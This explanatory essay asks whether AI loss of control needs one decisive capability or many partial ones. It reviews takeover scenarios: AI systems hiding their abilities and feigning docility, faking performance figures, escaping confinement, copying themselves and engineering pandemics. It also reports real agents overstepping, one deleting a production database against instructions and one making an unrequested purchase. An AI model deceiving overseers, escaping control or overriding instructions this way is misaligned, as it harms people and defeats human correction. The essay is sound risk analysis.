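# Does AI risk depend on one decisive capability, or on many pathways to loss of human control?

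## What loss of control means, and what would make a capability decisive

Loss of control would mean that people could no longer stop, correct or direct the AI systems they have built. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for policymakers, traces this worry back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. People who take it seriously disagree about what loss of control would require. Some imagine an AI system taking control through a single invention, such as a weapon that no army could counter. Others imagine many systems that are each good at something ordinary, such as breaking into computers, planning laboratory work, running factories or persuading people, and that together gain more power than people can take back. Someone who thinks such a weapon is impossible has an objection to the first scenario but still needs a separate one to the second.

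Many experts expect neither. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) describes a "replacement" view, in which AI does a large share of the work people do today, faster and more cheaply, while states and economies remain recognisable.

The AI systems that people might lose control of are mostly agents, which can run programs, browse the web, send messages and work through a series of steps towards a goal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, distinguishes agents from earlier generative models by this power to act directly on other systems. As of late 2026, developers run large teams of agents that work for days at a time. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that agents lost track of longer tasks and could not yet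 sustain the kind of operation that a loss of control would require. That conclusion quickly became outdated. The same report gave reason to expect this, because it showed that the length of task agents could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

### Four outcomes that set different bars

**Loss of control** is a situation in which people can no longer stop, correct or direct AI systems, whether temporarily or permanently. Published definitions differ mostly over how hard it must be to regain control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires that regaining control be "extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* requires that there be no clear path to regaining control, and it covers people passively ceding control as well as AI systems undermining it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose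 AI sets a lower bar, requiring only that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) counts any case in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) ties control to setting and achieving goals, and holds that people can lose some degree of control to AI far below superintelligence, and have been able to for a long time. Whether loss of control has already happened therefore depends largely on the definition used.

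**Takeover** is narrower than loss of control. It means that AI systems cause the loss of control by acting to gain power over people. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates adversarial cases, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control, from accidental ones. People might also lose control without a takeover if they depend on AI systems for so long that they forget how to run their own infrastructure, or if groups of AI systems interact too fast for anyone to step in. Some writers use "takeover" only for a more complete seizure of power. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt uses it to mean that AI systems working flagrantly against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. He excludes power that AI systems acquire through deals they make with people and largely honour.

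**Extinction** means that no living humans remain, and it needs a separate argument. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people live in many places and circumstances, so even an unprecedented global disaster would not imply that everyone dies. One has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. According to an article in Scientific American, if an AI system launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely still leave survivors.

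Even a complete takeover might not end in extinction. Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive at the time in expectation, with about a 25% chance of literal extinction. This is partly because keeping humans alive would take a tiny share of the resources eventually available to the AI systems, so even a very slight motive to do it could be enough. These estimates come from what Greenblatt calls low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. John Clark Levin replied on the forum LessWrong that either relatively few deaths or outright extinction is more likely, partly because humans would fight back rather than die passively as a by-product of industrial growth.

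**Permanent disempowerment** is the loss of humanity's meaningful influence over its long-term future and of any realistic means of restoring it. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that people could survive this, and even prosper materially. They distinguish it from irreversible civilisational collapse, in which people may survive but can never preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith makes it a separate premise that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He allows that a reader who is optimistic about the future that AI systems would create might reject this premise.

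These outcomes can occur separately. People could regain control after a takeover, so a takeover need not disempower them permanently. They could also gradually become permanently disempowered without any AI system ever having sought power. And a group that used an obedient AI system to make a pathogen could cause mass death without ever losing control of the system. Evidence for one outcome therefore supports another only with further argument.

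### Three degrees of severity

The most detailed attempt to grade losses of control comes from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) wrote its playbook for officials who already have laws to apply: California's Senate Bill 53, for example, counts loss of control among the incidents that frontier developers should report. They use two measures. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both stopping the AI system from doing more damage and halting the process that it has already set off. From these they derive three degrees:

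- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as the main example.

To see which of these the literature describes, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were detailed enough for them to estimate the monetary cost of the outcome.

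| Outcome of the scenario | Number | Estimated cost | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 4 | $543.5 trillion each | Strict |
| Engineered pandemic | 2 | $14.4 trillion; $120 trillion | Bounded |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 | $2.26 trillion; $13.3 trillion | Bounded |
| Economic disruption | 1 | $16.7 trillion | Bounded |
| War | 1 | $5.5 trillion | Bounded |
| Manipulation of people | 1 | $6.32 billion a year | Bounded |
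| Cybersecurity incident | 1 | $3 billion | Bounded |

The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion, an inflation-adjusted threshold that the US government has used to decide when a cyberattack on data is a national-level event. No published scenario fell below this threshold, so Stix and colleagues conclude that researchers do not mean deviations when they talk about loss of control. Their examples of deviation are real incidents. A coding system wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing, and OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.

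The plot is less informative than its two axes suggest. Stix and colleagues had no separate data on persistence, so they used the same cost estimate for both axes, which puts every scenario on a diagonal. The plot therefore can't show a disaster that is severe but brief, or a change that is mild but permanent, such as disempowerment in material comfort. The playbook excludes disempowerment as too uncertain, although two of its four extinction scenarios come from works about disempowerment. Both works treat extinction as a likely or salient form of it. Money is also a poor measure at the top of the scale, where human extinction costs less than five times as much as the worse pandemic.

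The bounded category also covers a huge range of outcomes, the most expensive of which costs 40,000 times as much as the least expensive. It includes both a pandemic on the scale of the Black Death and an email-writing assistant that makes people slightly more anxious and distrustful over several years. Stix and colleagues say they do not intend the boundaries to be exact. The degrees are useful as rough names for how bad an outcome is, but a bounded or strict loss of control could come from one extraordinary ability or from a dozen modest ones.

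### Decisive capabilities and decisive events

A decisive capability is a single ability that would be enough by itself to let AI systems overcome all human resistance. A partial capability helps towards control but would not be enough alone. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom's better-known term, decisive strategic advantage, names the lead that an actor would hold, one large enough for complete world domination, and not the ability that produced it.)

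Whether an ability is decisive depends partly on the society it is used against. An AI system that can break into any computer could shut down banks and power grids, but its ability would be only partial if people could still pull out cables, fall back on paper and radio, and send soldiers to the data centre. It would be much closer to decisive if weapons, communications and power stations all ran on software and nobody could operate them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers similar factors in its discussion of deployment: how critical the systems around an AI system are, what it can reach, and what it has permission to do.

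Nearly all the capabilities that researchers test for would be insufficient on their own to cause a loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven: acting autonomously on long plans, deception, inferring what people believe, awareness of its own situation (such as being in a test), evading oversight, persuasion, and copying itself to new machines. A loss of control would require several of these together, and experts do not agree on which ones or at what level. Stix and colleagues found the same disagreement, so they recommend limiting what AI systems can access instead of waiting for a settled list of dangerous capabilities.

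Uuk and colleagues assessed the evidence for eight such properties, drawing on 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. They rated six of the eight "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. They rated self-copying "speculative" because the two available studies pointed in opposite directions. They rated situational awareness "weakly implausible" because the methodologically strongest study found evidence against it, and the two studies in its favour could not distinguish self-knowledge from memorised text. Apart from the age of the models, the assessment is limited because it considered each property separately and did not try to model how the properties work together, which matters if the danger lies in their combination.

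"Decisive" also has a second meaning in this literature, which is easy to confuse with the first. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, found that researchers contrast a decisive loss of control, which is overt and quick, with an accumulative one, in which threats and weaknesses build up until something triggers the collapse. (Accumulative risk is the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's term.) According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public information, the older safety literature mostly treated loss of control as a threshold, where a sufficiently capable system either stays under human control or does not. In these discussions, "decisive" describes a short event in which control changes hands, regardless of how many abilities that event requires.

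One of the 12 scenarios, published by Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen in 2024, describes a sudden attack that depends on many partial capabilities. An AI system gains control of the data centre that trains it and fakes its performance figures so that nobody worries. It finds security flaws, escapes, and copies itself to other data centres around the world. Then it manipulates terrorist groups into making biological weapons and helps them do it, and they release the weapons everywhere at once. The AI system needed to be good at hacking, concealment, copying itself, persuasion and biology, and none of these abilities would have been enough alone.

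A slow loss of control could also come from a single ability. Suppose that an AI system is exceptional only at persuasion. Amadori and colleagues collect experts' fears that such a system might win public affection, make itself indispensable to influential people, and convince its developers to grant it more autonomy and resources. All of that could take ten years without any dramatic event. Stix and colleagues describe loss of control as potentially a creeping problem because it may be hard to say when control was lost. The speed of a takeover therefore does not show whether it would require one ability or many.

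### Chains of steps and alternative routes

Suppose a woman can get to work by train, bus or bicycle. The train will get her there only if she reaches the station on time, the line is running and there is room on board. An argument like this, in which every step must hold, is conjunctive, and a doubter needs to refute only one step. The claim that she will get to work at all is disjunctive because any one of the routes will do, so a rail strike is weak evidence that she won't get there. But if all three routes cross the same bridge, a flood that closes it keeps her at home. The bridge being open is a shared premise, a condition on which several routes depend.

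A pathway to loss of control is a sequence of steps that ends with people losing control. Like the train journey, it is completed only if every step happens. For a decisive capability to cause loss of control, it must be physically possible, AI systems must acquire it before anyone can defend against it, and they must use it. Those who argue from partial capabilities usually reply that there are many pathways and that refuting one leaves the others. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that a safeguard that blocks an essential step lowers the risk along that pathway, but that nobody can draw conclusions about the overall risk without checking the alternative routes and the weaknesses they share.

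However, an argument that involves many abilities is disjunctive only if one ability can substitute for another, so that a system that fails at biology can still make progress through hacking. If AI systems need hacking, biology and control of factories together, each added requirement makes the pathway less likely. It also matters whether the pathways share a requirement. The obvious candidate is that AI systems seek power, though people could lose control by accident or hand it over gradually without this.

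## One overwhelming technology: the argument of Bostrom and Yudkowsky

The best-known case for a decisive capability is in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argues that human brains have a slightly larger set of faculties than the brains of other animals, which lets people pass on knowledge and build up technology over generations. That small difference was enough to make people dominant on Earth. Something far more intelligent than people could invent technology much faster and could also out-plan them. Bostrom then asks whether such a system could control the world if that were its goal.

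### Six superpowers

Bostrom lists six tasks that would matter in a takeover and says a system has a "superpower" if it is good enough at one of them.

| Superpower | What it would let an AI system do |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Make itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Reach distant goals against intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Recruit people, or talk its way out of confinement |
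| Hacking | Steal money and computing power, hijack infrastructure and military robots |
| Technology research | Create weapons and surveillance systems |
| Economic productivity | Earn money to buy influence, services and hardware |

Bostrom sets a very high bar for a superpower. An AI system has the technology research superpower, for example, only if it is substantially better at research than the rest of civilisation combined. An AI system that was only the best chemist in the world would not qualify. Much of Bostrom's conclusion is therefore already in his definition. A sceptic can accept that a system with all six superpowers would win and still doubt that anyone will ever build one.

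Bostrom thinks that intelligence amplification yields the other abilities. A system that can improve its own mind can give itself whatever skills it lacks, including political ones. He allows that strategizing might do the same less directly, if the system manoeuvred human engineers into working on its intelligence. So although he lists six abilities, his argument is not about partial capabilities, because a system could start with one of the six and acquire the other five.

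Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases. First, researchers build a "seed AI" that can improve itself with their help. In the second phase, it becomes better at designing AI than they are, each improvement speeds up the next, and it gains all six superpowers. In the third, it prepares in secret, hiding how capable it has become and pretending to be docile. If its developers have confined it to an isolated computer, it persuades them to connect it to the internet or hacks its way out. It also finds robots, automated laboratories or paid helpers to act for it in the physical world. In the fourth phase, it is too strong to need secrecy and acts openly. It might kill everyone with a weapon already spread around the world in undetectably small amounts. Or it might not attack people directly, but destroy their habitat by covering the planet with solar panels and reactors. Bostrom also mentions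 hijacking politics, financial markets or existing weapons, but thinks these routes may be needlessly slow for a system that can build its own machines.

### How big a lead would be decisive

The last phase succeeds only if nobody else has anything comparable, so Bostrom's argument requires the leading system to hold a decisive strategic advantage. Leads in technology are usually short. He looked at six military and space technologies of the twentieth century, including the atomic bomb and the satellite, and found that the second country was one month to five years behind the first.

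A short lead could still be enough if progress speeds up. In Bostrom's example, an AI project needs a year to get from human-level ability to strong superintelligence. The first nine months are slow because people do most of the work. Then the system drives its own improvement and finishes in three months. A project six months ahead of its nearest rival would become strongly superintelligent three months before the rival reached the fast phase.

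Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected to this in a guest contribution to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book. He wrote that new technologies normally spread, and that a small group with a better technology still does less research than everyone else combined. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One reader replied that the team would not have to outproduce everybody, because it could take on only the world's armies, or steal. Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold gain would leave the team smaller than those armies, and that a rich AI company was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to get away with large-scale theft. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in ability could be decisive, especially if it took the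 world by surprise.

The multiple Christiano asked for depends on the size of the team. By the same arithmetic, a company that spent $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold gain, so his objection has weakened as AI budgets have grown. Another objection, about the speed of takeoff, has become stronger. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, a series of essays on possible routes to world domination, points out that Bostrom's generation imagined AI programs that could rewrite themselves in hours. Today's large language models need long training runs, which suggests a takeoff of months or years with several projects close together. Grace adds that copies of one AI model could together be more capable than all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different people would control different copies.

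Being the only owner of a powerful weapon may not be decisive either. The United States alone had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and Bostrom thinks it may have been able to achieve a decisive military advantage in those years. A participant in Grace's reading group doubted this, because the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and the loss of a few cities might only have prompted it to overrun the rest of Europe. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* argues more generally that an attacker must also prevent retaliation, for instance by destroying every missile submarine at once. Bostrom answers that conquest becomes easier as the technological gap widens, until one side could disarm the others "at the press of a button", but this leaves open which technology would do the disarming.

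### Molecular machines

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superintelligence since the early 2000s, has the most specific answer. In his scenario, which Bostrom also retells, an AI system works out how to design proteins that fold into working parts. It emails the DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes the molecules to order. The laboratory sends vials to someone the system has paid or tricked, and that person mixes the contents. The proteins assemble themselves into a crude machine that can take instructions, perhaps as sound from a loudspeaker. That machine builds a better one, and so on until the system has molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom.

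In Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), the final products are "diamondoid bacteria", tiny machines that copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air. They spread through the atmosphere and hide in people's blood until a timer triggers them to kill everyone within the same second. There is no war, and people cannot learn from a first defeat. The AI system would not need human industry afterwards.

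This scenario is one of the clearest examples in the literature of a single decisive capability. Bostrom notes that only the first and last steps, designing the proteins and improving the machines, require superhuman technology research. The other steps need only human intelligence, since people persuade strangers online to do foolish things every day.

Yudkowsky observes that critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and that they stopped raising this objection after DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did it. He has a point about the critics, but AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins it was given, while the scenario requires an AI system to design a set of new proteins that work together as a factory.

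### Whether anyone could build them, and how fast

A group of researchers has tried a different approach to building such machines. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed in the 1980s and 1990s that factories could be shrunk to the size of molecules, and in the early 2000s the Nanofactory Collaboration set out to build one from diamond-like carbon. Diamond is attractive because all its bonds are strong, whereas parts of a folded protein are held in place by weak forces, so heat can unfold it.

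A computational physicist who writes as titotal described the history of the project in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023). One of the project's papers examined the most basic operation, in which a tool places a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Nothing that small can grip by friction, so the tool has to form a chemical bond with its cargo and then break it. The carbon tends to come away with the tool again, because that takes less energy than leaving it behind. In the researchers' simulations, a tool with a germanium tip failed four times out of five and one with a silicon tip failed every time. A later paper reported that the germanium tool worked reliably, which titotal finds hard to believe. The simulations also showed that two loaded tools would fuse together if they met.

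Only one team of experimenters joined the project, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. They gave up on diamond after ten months. Hardly anyone can image the relevant diamond surface at the scale of atoms, so they had no practical way to check whether an atom had gone where they put it. They switched to silicon and flipped a mechanical switch made of atoms. The collaboration had hoped to sell nanofactories by 2030, but its published work appears to stop in the early 2010s.

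Yudkowsky's machines would also have to do more than the desktop device proposed in the Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?*, which needs a supply of gas such as propane, electrical power and cooling. A diamond bacterium would have to find its own energy and materials outdoors. The essay *Grey goo is unlikely* gives examples of the obstacles facing self-copying machines. Large differences in temperature cannot last over tiny distances, so the machines could not melt material as a 3D printer does. A machine made of anything rare would run short of it, much as a lack of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria.

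Molecular factories may still be possible. titotal guesses that at the current rate of research they are at least 60 years away, if they ever come, and thinks they probably won't be made of diamond. Work with DNA has gone better. Researchers have folded it into cubes and flasks, and one team used a DNA device against tumours in mice. Living cells also already copy themselves, so one commenter said that highly engineered bacteria could do the killing without any diamond.

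Yudkowsky argues that an AI system could skip the decades of trial and error because a much better mind would need much less evidence. In theory, each bit of information can rule out half of the remaining possibilities, and human scientists learn far less efficiently than that. His example is AlphaZero, which surpassed human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself.

But a computer can simulate Go perfectly. titotal points out that the equations of quantum chemistry are too hard to solve exactly, and that good approximate simulations can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. Laboratory work also depends on deliveries, sample preparation and finding out why the last attempt failed. A brilliant mind can infer more from the data it has, but it cannot infer a fact about a surface that nobody has managed to observe. Commenters replied that a patient AI system could wait weeks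 or months for a simulation, and could run robotic laboratories. titotal's forecast covered only about a decade and assumed no intelligence explosion, whereas Bostrom and Yudkowsky assume there will be one. AI has also become far more useful in research since 2023, when titotal used it mainly for coding and paperwork.

On this evidence, an AI system seems unlikely to get from emailing DNA sequences to building world-killing machines quickly, without long experiments. It is more believable that it would first spend years running secret laboratories, but people would then have years to notice.

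### If nanotechnology is only an example

Yudkowsky presents the nanomachines as an illustration. He calls them a "lower bound", meaning that a superintelligence would do at least this well, and probably better in some way that no human would think of. Bostrom says much the same about every concrete scenario. But a lower bound has to be something the system could really do, and an AI system might not be able to build nanomachines from a beaker of proteins even if they break no law of physics.

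Readers of titotal's article disagreed about how much a failed example should weaken an argument. One imagined a passenger, Alice, who says ten times that a ship will sink because its boilers are about to explode. When an expert shows that the boilers are fine, Alice says that the ship will hit a sandbar instead. She may be right, but her listeners should now trust her somewhat less. Another reader objected that Alice's real warning was about a saboteur on board, and that the boilers were only her answer when people asked how anyone could sink a ship. The first argument is slightly stronger, because people choose their clearest example, and if it fails, their confidence should drop at least a little.

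Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks there is a 50% chance that nanomachines would work for a superintelligence and, independently, a 60% chance that some other technology would. The chance that at least one would work is 1 − (0.5 × 0.4), or 80%. Proof that nanomachines wouldn't work would lower that to 60%. In this form the argument is disjunctive, and *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* treats it that way, listing nanotechnology as one of eight candidate routes, alongside drone swarms, cyberweapons, biological weapons and "unknown unknowns".

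However, the routes are not really independent. Slow experiments would hold up almost any new physical technology, so the strongest part of titotal's case lowers the 60% as well. Each route also relies on an AI system that is far better than humanity at invention and planning. If nanotechnology is only one example of what such a system could produce, the decisive capability is its general intelligence, and showing that one weapon wouldn't work barely weakens the argument. A sceptic has to dispute either that intelligence alone brings that much power or that AI systems will get so far ahead.

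The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed the link between intelligence and power in a review quoted in Grace's *Superintelligence 8*. Bostrom emphasises that a small increase in brain size gave people enormous power, but Davis pointed out that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. A superintelligence might have as much power over people as a person has over a mouse, or only as much as an elephant has over a mouse. A participant in Grace's discussion added that human power may come less from general intelligence than from the ability to store and share knowledge. This objection is weaker now than in 2014, since AI companies train their models on a large part of what people have written. It still applies to factories and laboratories, which an AI can't acquire by training on text.

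In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, James Fodor objects that Bostrom never settles what intelligence is and uses three different conceptions of it. If intelligence means skill at mental tasks, Bostrom has to show that it leads to power. If it means the ability to get what one wants, it leads to power by definition, but Bostrom can't assume that a system will keep gaining it by improving its own code.

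### The chess argument

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute restated the case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In the book's long scenario, a company called Galvanic trains an AI system called Sable, which reasons in a form that its developers can't read. Sable escapes to outside computers, acquires money and gets people to work for it. Later it engineers a virus that causes cancer, and the survivors turn to AI for treatments and to robots for labour, which gives Sable more resources. It doesn't become intelligent enough to design molecular machines and do without people until near the end. For most of the story it relies on hacking, persuasion and biology, and it gains the overwhelming technology after people have already lost much of their ability to resist.

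Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect events to follow this story. They argue that one can predict the result without predicting how it will come about. For example, we know that an ice cube in hot water will melt, even though we can't say where each molecule will end up. Similarly, a beginner can be sure that he will lose to a top chess program, even though he can't predict its moves, which would require playing as well as the program does.

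They are right that failing to think of a winning move is poor evidence that there isn't one. But the beginner can be confident of losing to a chess program because such programs have played huge numbers of games, and their ratings measure how much stronger they are at this exact game. No comparable rating measures an AI system's ability to take over the world. Bostrom himself writes that if someone established that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could actually do.

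In chess, both players can also see the whole board, and a program can examine millions of positions before it moves. An AI system planning a takeover would not know which of its messages people were reading, which computers were traps, or whether its new weapon worked, and testing the weapon might give it away. People would be uncertain too, perhaps more so, so the uncertainty would not necessarily favour them, but it would make a single contest harder to predict. A much better poker player will almost certainly be ahead after a thousand hands but may lose the next one, and an AI system that people catch in its first attempt may not get another. It could lower that risk by waiting until it was almost sure to win, as Bostrom expects it to, but waiting would give rivals time to catch up and investigators time to look for signs of its plan.

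People could have AI systems on their side too, though this may help less than it seems. A member of Grace's reading group cited a match in which the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, assisted by an older chess program, lost 3.5 to 0.5 to a newer program playing alone.

Chess players begin with equal forces, whereas an AI system might begin with some rented computers and face people who own the power stations, factories and armies. Skill can make up for a good deal of missing material. A strong chess program can start without its queen and still beat a beginner. But a player with only a king can never deliver checkmate, however skilled they are. The strength of an AI system's starting position would depend on what people had already handed over to it, including money, computing power, robots and access to weapons.

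Another member of the group offered the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as examples of a decisive strategic advantage, since Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each defeated millions of people with a few hundred men and better technology. Others objected that the Spanish had also brought diseases to which local people had no immunity, taken rulers hostage, and won many local allies who hoped to gain from the old rulers' fall. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI system could find allies in the same way. Its takeover might look like a world war between groups of people, with the AI system advising one side and somehow in charge when the fighting stopped. This is a reasonable defence of the comparison, but it means that the conquistadors did not win by one overwhelming technology.

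## Many ordinary minds: the arguments of Sotala and Karnofsky

Bostrom and Yudkowsky assume an AI system far more intelligent than any person. Two later writers argued that much less would be enough. Kaj Sotala asked what an AI system could do without a lead big enough for world domination. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked what would happen if AI systems were no more intelligent than people but there were hundreds of millions of them.

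### A lower bar than world domination

Critics often dismissed the danger of AI because they doubted one step in the standard story, in which a superintelligence escapes and takes over. Sotala wrote the book chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* in response. In his 2018 summary of the chapter, he agrees that such a specific story is easy to doubt, so he looks for alternatives to each step.

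Sotala thinks a catastrophe requires less than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, which is enough for complete world domination. An AI system could destroy most of humanity and itself in the same attack without ever dominating the world. He therefore defines a **major strategic advantage** as a lead "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society", where a catastrophe does serious damage worldwide and kills at least ten million people. Some defences might prevent world domination but not a catastrophe.

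The lower bar makes the claim easier to defend, but it also means the claim covers disasters that people survive and bring under control. The leader of a nuclear power can already kill far more than ten million people and still can't rule the world, and an AI system with a major strategic advantage could be in a similar position. Sotala connects disaster to loss of control by arguing that a disaster would weaken institutions and make long-term planning harder, so the next AI project might fail even more badly. That could happen, but a disaster might also frighten governments into shutting such projects down.

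### Ability, freedom and a reason to attack

Sotala describes four ways in which AI systems could become powerful enough:

- One AI system pulls far ahead of humanity because it runs in more copies, thinks faster or becomes more intelligent.
- Many AI systems trade with each other until their economy outgrows the human one. In one scenario he cites, they grow from the equivalent of 30,000 people to 5 billion in a decade.
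- People gradually hand over power because automation is cheaper and works better.
- AI systems become good enough at a few "crucial capabilities", such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation.

How strong a crucial capability would need to be depends on the defences it faces, as with decisive capabilities. Sotala uses the concept to answer critics who say that superintelligence is a confused idea because intelligence has many dimensions. An AI system would need to excel only in the dimensions that matter for doing harm, and perhaps not even in those. The Soviet Union could produce 90 to 100 tons of smallpox virus a year, and Sotala thinks the world has avoided catastrophic attacks with such weapons because of the values of the people in charge, not because the attacks would take superhuman skill. A single crucial capability might therefore be enough to cause a catastrophe,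 but only part of what a takeover would require. Crucial capabilities can also support each other. For example, an AI system that can hack could steal secrets to use for blackmail.

An AI system also has to be free to act. It might escape through a technical flaw or by manipulating the people who guard it. Its owners might also release it to make money or commit crimes, or because they think confinement is wrong or mistakenly believe the system is harmless. Someone who was dying or losing a war might release it in desperation. Sotala adds that an AI system could stay confined and still be in charge if its advice had never been wrong and no manager wanted to risk their job by overruling it.

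Finally, it needs a reason to attack. Sotala borrows a simple model from the researcher Carl Shulman, in which a rational AI system attacks if

P × U(success) + (1 − P) × U(failure) > U(cooperation)

Here P is the system's estimate of the chance that the attack succeeds, and U is how much the system values each result. Suppose success is worth 100 to it, failure 0 and continued cooperation 30. It will attack only if P is above 30%. If it then learns that a rival AI system is about to take over, cooperation may be worth only 5, and a 6% chance of success will be enough. Bostrom expects an AI system to wait until it is almost sure of winning, but this model implies that a weak system under time pressure might attack at much lower odds. However, an attack that wrecked the power grid would also cut off the AI system's own electricity, which gives it a reason to hold back.

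Sotala combines these elements into four example scenarios.

| Scenario | Advantage | Source of power | How AI gets free | Number of AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classic takeover | Decisive | Intelligence explosion | Escapes | One |
| The gradual takeover | Major | Gradual handover | Owners release it for profit | Many |
| The wars of the desperate AIs | Major | Crucial capabilities | Escapes | Many |
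| Is humanity feeling lucky? | Decisive | Crucial capabilities | Confined, but in charge in practice | One |

In the third scenario, which follows from the model above, several AI systems attack even though they expect to lose, because each fears that a stronger one will act first. They do catastrophic damage before people contain them. In the fourth, Google takes the advice of a strategy AI until the company is too powerful for anyone to stop. The routes can also occur in sequence. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), an earlier series of blog posts, Sotala noted that an AI system that had slowly gained a great deal of power might then find a way to increase it suddenly.

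Refuting the classic takeover scenario doesn't refute the others in the table, but each of them still requires the ability, the freedom and usually a motive. Sotala mostly leaves aside whether AI systems would have harmful goals, and he doesn't estimate how likely any of the scenarios is.

### Karnofsky's count of the copies

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), published on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky asks whether AI systems could defeat humanity without the superpowers that Bostrom described. He imagines systems that can do the same intellectual work as a person working remotely, and assumes for the sake of argument that they want to overthrow humanity and will work together. By "defeat" he means that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

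His estimate relies on the fact that training an AI model takes far more computing power than running it. Once the training is over, the same computers can run a huge number of copies. Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the computing needs of future AI partly by comparison with the human brain. He makes four main assumptions:

- The first human-level AI arrives around 2036, as a single model from a single training run.
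- Training it takes 10³⁰ calculations, which is ten times what Cotra's central estimate allows for in 2036.
- Running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations per second, a tenth of Cotra's central estimate.
- The developer can spend as much computing power on running copies as it spent on training.

Dividing the first number by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or about 300 million years, so the developer could run about 300 million copies for a year. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. Karnofsky thinks billions of copies could soon follow, because the AI systems could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.

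### How well the estimate fits 2026

Karnofsky's assumption about the computing power needed to run a copy has held up well. *Is a compute crunch coming* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, models the computing needs of Kimi K2.6, a large open model. Its figures imply roughly 10¹¹ calculations for each token, a word fragment that language models read or write. A copy that wrote 35 tokens per second, and read 25 for each one it wrote, would need about 10¹⁴ calculations per second, which matches his figure.

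The training figure fits much less well. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model to use more than 10²⁶ calculations. That is a ten-thousandth of what Karnofsky assumed, so the same method gives a ten-thousandth as many copies. But AI companies now own or rent far more computers than a single training run needs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, each specified to do about 2 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second.

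| Computing power | Calculations | Copies it could run for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Training run that Karnofsky assumed for 2036 | 10³⁰ | 300 million |
| Training run of Grok-3 | 10²⁶ | 30,000 |
| OpenAI's whole fleet of late 2025, used for a year | 10²⁹ | 34 million |

Real chips fall well short of their specifications, so the last number is too high, but other estimates are of a similar size. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated tens of millions in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*. Epoch AI's study of the compute crunch found that Nvidia's newest chips, about 40% of the world's supply, could produce 500 million tokens per second on very long tasks at the end of 2025. That is enough for 14 million agents writing 35 tokens per second each. The study projected that capacity would grow by 3.4 times over the next year, which would be enough for nearly 50 million. In October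 2026, Li and Bye of Epoch AI wrote that the expansion under way could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

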